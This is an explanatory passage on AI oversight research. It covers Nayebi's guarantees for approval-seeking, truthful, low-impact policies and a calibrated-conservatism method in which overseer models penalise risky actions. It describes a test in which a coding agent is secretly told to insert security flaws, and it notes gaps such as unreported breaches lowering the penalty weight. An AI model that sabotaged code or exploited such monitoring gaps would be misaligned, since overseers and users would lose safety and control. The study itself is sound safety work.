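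Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy under these weights always waits for approval, tells the truth and has no measured impact. This doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. To show that they do, Nayebi relies on Carey and Everitt's result and assumes that the person is vigilant and that shutdown is safe.

The guarantees weaken over many rounds if the AI has learned its scores imperfectly. The limit on the probability of a failure includes a factor that grows with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, that factor is about 17 for 10 rounds and more than 1,700 for 50, so the limit is useful only if the errors in the scores are tiny. A separate result limits the gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. Over 50 rounds, it guarantees only that the chance of this loss passing 0.9 is at most about 99 per cent, even if none of the other failures occur.

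### Limiting how often violations happen

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows some violations and controls how often they happen. A main agent scores each possible action for usefulness. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, also score each action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action is from its score for a safe default action. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

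After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the target rate of violations and η sets how quickly the weight λ changes. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, so λ has no net change when one action in twenty is a violation.

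The proof relies on λ eventually becoming large enough for the agent to choose the default every time. If that happens at $\bar\lambda$, the average loss over the first T actions is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}$$

If λ starts at 0 and $\bar\lambda$ is 3, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 5.4 per cent after 3,000. The limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

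The researchers tested this with a coding agent secretly instructed to insert a security flaw in its most thorough solution about half the time. With a 5 per cent target, the system chose a flawed solution in 5.0 per cent of 300 tasks, compared with 55 per cent without oversight. It also solved fewer tasks, 14.3 per cent instead of 29 per cent. A system that always chose the default solved 12 per cent.

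The overseers in this test rated how suspicious the code looked, not how it affected people's abilities. A designer could try to apply the method to a person's abilities by setting ℓ to 1 whenever an action pushes one of that person's goals below its floor. At a 5 per cent target, 10,000 actions could still include about 500 breaches, some large or permanent.

The default action would also have to be safe for every goal. If an AI drives its owner into town and the owner has sold their bicycle, doing nothing is not a safe default because the owner may have no other way to get there.

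The system would also need a report of each breach. The proof still holds if reports are noisy or arrive within a fixed delay, but people mostly notice losses that affect what they are doing. If a robot throws out the paint while its owner is repairing the bicycle, the owner may not look for the paint for a year, or ever. Without a report, the system would record the action as safe and lower the penalty weight.
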